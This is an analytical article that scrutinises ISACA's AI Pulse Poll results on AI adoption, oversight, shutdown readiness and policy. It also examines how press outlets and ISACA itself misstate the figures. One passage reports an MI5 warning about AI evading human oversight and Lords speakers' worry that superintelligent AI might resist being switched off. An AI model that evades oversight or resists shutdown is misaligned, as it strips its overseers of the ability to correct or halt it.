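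ISACA also asked how humans oversee what AI does. Thirty-six percent said people approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26 percent said they review selected decisions or patterns afterward, 11 percent said they step in only when alerted, and 20 percent didn't know. ISACA concluded that much AI activity appears to happen without human oversight, but the first three answers add up to 73 percent who reported some human role. The 36 percent is a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure how many actions people approve. Whether approval is desirable depends on the action, since a person who must approve thousands of routine decisions a day is unlikely to read them.

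Only 18 percent said their organization requires staff to disclose substantial use of AI in work products and enforces the rule. Another 20 percent said theirs has a rule but doesn't enforce it consistently, which brings the total with a rule to 38 percent. A further 32 percent said theirs has no rule. The published answers don't account for the remaining 30 percent.

Respondents disagreed about who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Worldwide, the most common answer was the board or executives (28 percent), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18 percent) and the chief information security officer (13 percent), and 20 percent didn't know. The share naming the board or an executive was 38 percent in Europe and about half in Oceania, according to KBI.Media, so the worldwide figure is a poor guide to any one region.

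Finally, 43 percent had high confidence that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators, and 27 percent had little or none. "High" overstates the first figure, because it includes people who were only fairly confident. In a blog post on the same results, ISACA (2026) describes the 43 percent as "completely or fairly confident", and in Europe only 11 percent were completely confident.

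### What "don't know" can mean

ISACA reads the 56 percent as a sign that organizations are unprepared. In its commentary, it calls the shutdown results "a basic readiness problem" and argues that an organization is less resilient than it looks on paper if it can't quickly say who may halt a system and how fast. The figure may instead reflect respondents whose jobs don't cover shutdowns. A privacy officer, for example, may not know how long a shutdown takes even if the company's operations team rehearses one every month.

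The headline figure doesn't show whether the people who would take part in a shutdown know how long it would take. Suppose that half of the respondents would take part and half would not. If 12 percent of the first group and everyone in the second answered "don't know", the total would be 56 percent, and most organizations could be well prepared. If 56 percent of each group gave that answer, the total would be the same, but many of the people who would take part would be unable to estimate how long a shutdown takes.

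The pattern across questions somewhat supports the second reading. At most 7 percent of respondents were unsure whether their employer had an AI policy, compared with 20 percent for accountability, 20 percent for human oversight, 39 percent for a documented shutdown process and 56 percent for the time needed to halt a system. Uncertainty grows as the questions move from documents that auditors and risk managers read to operations that other people run.

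That can't be the whole explanation. At least 17 percent of respondents (56 minus 39) gave a definite answer about whether a documented process existed but didn't know how long a shutdown would take. Ignorance of the subject is a weaker excuse for them. Some may have known that there was no process, or that nobody had tested it, in which case "don't know" is the correct answer and a sign of poor preparation. The 39 percent who didn't know whether a process existed are also harder to excuse than the 56 percent, because IT auditors routinely check whether documented controls exist. The 56 percent figure probably overstates how many organizations are unprepared, though the problem is real.

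A third of European respondents couldn't say whether they had been hit by an AI-powered cyberattack. Their job roles may partly explain this, but even a security team that handled an attack may be unable to tell whether AI was used, because a phishing email written by AI can look just like one written by a person.

A breakdown by role would help considerably to explain the shutdown result. It would need to separate people who would order or carry out a shutdown, such as incident responders, security managers and the owners of AI systems, from auditors, privacy staff and consultants. If few people in the first group answered "don't know", the 56 percent would mostly reflect whom ISACA asked. If close to 56 percent of that group gave that answer, ISACA's reading would be right. Neither the global releases nor the text of the poll page from ISACA (2026) includes such a breakdown, though it should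 be feasible with more than 3,400 respondents. Two groups of 500 would be enough to tell differences of more than about six points from chance.

The SANS survey shows why the groups have to be that large. Half of 57 senior security leaders reported a formal AI risk management program, compared with 36 percent of the 536 practitioners, who answered an identically worded question. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception. But with only 57 leaders, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 14 points, and the leaders may not work at the same organizations as the practitioners. Asking several people at each employer would avoid the problem of comparing different organizations. If the head of security operations could give a shutdown time and the auditor couldn't, the organization might be ready and the auditor might just not know the time.

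## How the results have been used, and how to cite them

ISACA's main argument from the poll is that companies adopt AI faster than they learn to govern it. It usually makes this argument in press releases that also advertise its AI courses and credentials.

### The poll and ISACA's products

In May 2024, ISACA launched three courses in the same release as that year's poll results. They covered AI basics, auditing generative AI and AI governance. ISACA also pointed readers to its template for an AI policy. In August, it launched three more courses in a release that opened with another result from the 2024 poll.

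ISACA's AI credentials came later, starting with Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), which it had just introduced when it published the 2025 results. It announced Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) for that August and planned Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) for April 2026, between the preview of that year's results and the full release. ISACA began the headline for AAIR's launch with "As AI Adoption Outpaces Controls", which is also the poll's main message. In October, ISACA (2026) listed a fourth credential, Advanced in AI Governance, as a beta.

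AAIA and AAISM are add-ons to existing qualifications. Holders of CISA and of several accounting and audit qualifications can take AAIA, and holders of CISM or of CISSP, another security certificate, can take AAISM. Many of the poll's respondents are therefore probably potential customers.

ISACA has a reasonable case that people in these jobs need training. In 2025, 84 percent of respondents rated their AI expertise as beginner or intermediate, although auditing and securing AI systems is increasingly part of their work. ISACA also reported that 89 percent would need AI training within two years to keep their jobs or advance their careers. In Europe, the share who expected to need more AI skills within six months rose from 42 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2026.

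Other surveys also suggest that employers give too little guidance. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) covers a poll of office workers by the International Society of Automation, which is unrelated to ISACA. Some of the software staff whom Verì interviewed asked for more training or weren't sure whether they could use sensitive work information with AI tools.

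The 89 percent is weaker evidence of a need for training than it looks, because it combines people who fear losing their jobs with people who would like a promotion. Holders of ISACA's certificates also have to earn education credits regardless of AI, and the August 2024 courses count toward those credits. Even a real need for training wouldn't show that ISACA's courses meet it, and ISACA's releases don't compare people who took the courses with people who didn't.

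ISACA's commercial interest gives it a reason to ask about shortcomings, to lead with the worrying answers and to put "only" in front of a number. It could instead have led with the ten-point rise in formal policies within a year. But this interest isn't evidence that ISACA altered any numbers, and it also publishes results that weaken its sales pitch, such as the rise in training for all staff from 22 to 33 percent.

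In an August 2024 release meant to sell courses, ISACA wrote that "5 percent" of respondents would need AI training within two years. The figure in its May release was 85 percent, so ISACA evidently dropped the 8. This was almost certainly carelessness, since the error worked against ISACA's interest by making demand for training look negligible.

ISACA's interpretation of its results calls for more caution than the figures themselves. In the European preview of March 2026, ISACA (2026) quoted its chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, as saying that the gap between deployment and governance "is not closing; it is growing". The worldwide results don't show a growing gap. The share of respondents reporting AI use exceeded the share reporting a formal, comprehensive policy by 55 percentage points in 2024, 53 in 2025 and 52 in 2026.

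Dimitriadis could still be right about how deeply companies rely on AI, since the poll can't detect growth from ten users to a thousand at the same employer. It also doesn't show whether readiness for incidents is getting better or worse, because ISACA's global releases for 2024 and 2025 have no shutdown results to compare with those of 2026.

### How figures change as they travel

Several widely available reports of the results differ from what ISACA measured. The table draws on ISACA, Infosecurity Magazine, iTnews' *Companies fall behind on AI policies and training*, SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) and IANS's *86 pc Indian employees use AI, but ROI and governance lag* (2026).

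| Publisher | Published wording | What ISACA measured |
|---|---|---|
| iTnews, on 2024 | "only 15 percent of companies have AI guidelines" | 15% of respondents reported a formal, comprehensive policy |
| ISACA, 2025 release on KBI.Media | "81% Using AI At Work" | 81% of respondents believed that employees in their organization used AI |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on 2026 | "fewer than half have any form of AI safety or security policies" | 38% reported a formal, comprehensive policy and 30% a limited one |
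| SC Media, on 2026 | "90% of organizations believe employees are using AI" | 90% of respondents believed this |
| IANS, on 2026 | "86 per cent of employees in India use artificial intelligence" | apparently, 86% of 265 Indian respondents believed that employees used AI |

The error about the 15 percent began with ISACA, which shortened the answer to "AI policies" in its release. A year later it reported that 28 percent had a "formal, comprehensive policy", up from 15 percent, which shows that the earlier figure also referred to formal, comprehensive policies. A journalist reading only the 2024 release couldn't have known this. But iTnews then changed the term to the even weaker "guidelines", and a company with only informal guidelines isn't among the 15 percent. The share with any policy in 2024 is unknown and could have been much higher.

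The 2025 release on KBI.Media words the 28 percent finding in three ways. The headline uses "a policy", the second paragraph uses "a formal AI policy", and a later passage uses "a formal, comprehensive policy", which is the only complete wording.

Infosecurity Magazine's statement contradicts the figures in its own article, which include the share with a limited policy. The reporter may have meant policies about safety or security, but ISACA's release contains no such result. Most likely, someone read the 38 percent as the share with any policy.

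The article also lists four results under the worldwide sample of 3,400, but they are identical to figures ISACA published for its 681 European respondents. They are the results on phishing (71 percent) and authenticating digital information (58 percent), the 38 percent who trusted traditional threat detection less, and the 43 percent who said AI had improved their organization's ability to detect and respond to threats. ISACA's global release includes none of the four. Salivio (2026), in *Europe firms in dark over AI cyberattacks, ISACA finds*, correctly attributes the first three to Europeans.

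The worldwide values are unlikely to be the same. Of 15 other results that ISACA published for both Europe and the world in 2026, only three are equal. If each of the four figures independently had the same one-in-five chance of matching, all four would match about once in 600 times. Infosecurity Magazine therefore probably mixed up the two releases, though only ISACA's worldwide values could prove it. Until ISACA publishes them, the four figures are safe to cite only for Europe.

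SC Media's brief summarizes an article about the poll from another outlet, ARN, and somewhere in these retellings "respondents" became "organizations". The brief also describes the risks as especially serious for smaller businesses, but ISACA's release doesn't break down results by employer size, so the poll can't support that claim.

IANS, an Indian news agency, and CIO Insider published nearly the same claim about Indian employees on the same day. Both outlets probably worked from one ISACA release for India. If they did, the mistake may be ISACA's own, and neither article confirms the other.

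Accurate wording takes little extra space. HCAMag's *'Significantly lacking': Organisations falling short on AI policies* reports that "81% of the respondents believe employees in their organisation use AI", which attributes the figure to the respondents and presents it as their belief.

An ISACA figure about AI may also come from a different survey. Mascellino (2026) reported in September, in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, that 71 percent of organizations had not run AI incident response exercises. ISACA's releases on the AI Pulse Poll don't include this result, so it apparently comes from another study. The phrase "ISACA pulse poll" is also ambiguous, because ISACA runs a Tech Trends and Priorities Pulse Poll as well.

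Checking ISACA's own publications doesn't always settle a number either, because they give two figures for automating repetitive tasks in 2025. ISACA's website gives 40 percent, as does the KBI.Media version, but the version that ISACA (2025) sent through Business Wire gives 50 percent. The 2026 figure is 50 percent, so automation either rose by ten points or didn't change, depending on which 2025 figure is right.

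### The poll in policy debates

ISACA and some trade writers connect the results to AI regulation, but some of what they wrote is out of date or was wrong from the start.

In its March 2026 preview for Europe, ISACA described the EU AI Act as "now moving into enforcement". This was fair at the time, because the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July, an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Other parts of the Act, including its bans on certain practices, already apply. Anyone who repeats ISACA's description should add the new dates.

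The poll's results also don't measure compliance with the Act. The Act requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to interrupt it, but ISACA asked about halting "an AI system" of any kind. Many respondents who couldn't give a shutdown time may work for employers that will never have this duty. The Act doesn't require every employer to have a general AI policy or to make staff disclose that they used AI on a document.

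ISACA reports that 45 percent of European organizations cite the EU AI Act as a governance framework, while 26 percent cite the voluntary AI framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Another 26 percent follow no framework. An organization can cite the Act without meeting its requirements, so the 45 percent figure does not measure compliance.

In Britain, Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk* (2026) introduced the European results with a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI that evades human oversight. According to the paper, he gave Parliament this warning "earlier this year". According to the House of Lords Library, however, he gave it in MI5's annual threat update on 16 October 2025 and was describing "potential future risks". The House of Lords debated the matter on 8 January 2026.

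No speaker in that debate cited the poll. ISACA's 2026 fieldwork began four weeks later, and Hansard (2026), the official record, does not mention the earlier waves. Politicians do use figures of this kind, though. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones cited figures from another professional body, the Institution of Engineering and Technology, including that 46 percent of senior management do not understand AI.

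Compare the Cloud suggests that the Lords' question also applies inside companies, but the link is loose. Many speakers were worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all intellectual tasks and might resist being switched off. A company that doesn't know how quickly it can disable a chatbot has a much more ordinary problem.

Britain had no AI-specific law at the time of the debate. In another Lords debate in June 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, a speaker described regulation across all sectors as still to come.

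IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) links the poll to a policy that the Australian government had already dropped. It reports that half of the respondents in Oceania hold boards and executives accountable for harm caused by AI, and says this fits government policy, which "has signalled mandatory guardrails" for high-risk systems. But the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relies on existing laws instead, as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* explains. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* confirms that established laws remain the foundation.

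IDM had already covered the change itself, in *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The remark about guardrails doesn't appear in the Oceania version of ISACA's release, so IDM probably added it. The comparison would have been weak even under the old policy, because people's opinions about who is accountable for harm don't show what they think the law should require.

A general web search and a search of research preprints found no official or scholarly works that cite the poll. Neither search covered the catalogs of standards bodies or medical journals, so some citations may exist. For now, the poll's visible influence is mostly in ISACA's own material and the trade press.

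### How to cite a figure

Five checks would have prevented most of the errors above.

1. **Wave.** Give the year, and make sure that the figure comes from the AI Pulse Poll and not from another ISACA survey.
2. **Population.** Write that the respondents are professionals in IT audit, security, risk, privacy and related fields, and give their number. Don't turn them into "employees" or "organizations".
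3. **Answer category.** Copy the exact answer, such as "formal, comprehensive policy". Keep "believe" where respondents were judging what their colleagues do.
4. **Region.** Look for the number of respondents and the region, which ISACA's European releases give in a note at the end. A total of 681, for example, means Europe in 2026.
5. **Original release.** Find the figure in ISACA's own text. If two versions disagree, compare them with a regional version or with the next year's release, where ISACA often repeats the old figure. If the figure appears only in the press, say so.

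The 2025 headline on KBI.Media is a good one to correct. After "81% Using AI At Work", it continues "But Only 28% Of Firms Have A Policy In Place". A better headline would be:

> ISACA 2025 poll: 81% of respondents believe colleagues use AI, 28% report formal, comprehensive policy

This is three words shorter than the original. The first sentence of the article can supply the rest:

> In ISACA's 2025 AI Pulse Poll of 3,029 professionals in IT audit, security, risk, privacy and related fields worldwide, 81 percent said they believed employees in their organization used AI, and 28 percent said their organization had a formal, comprehensive AI policy.
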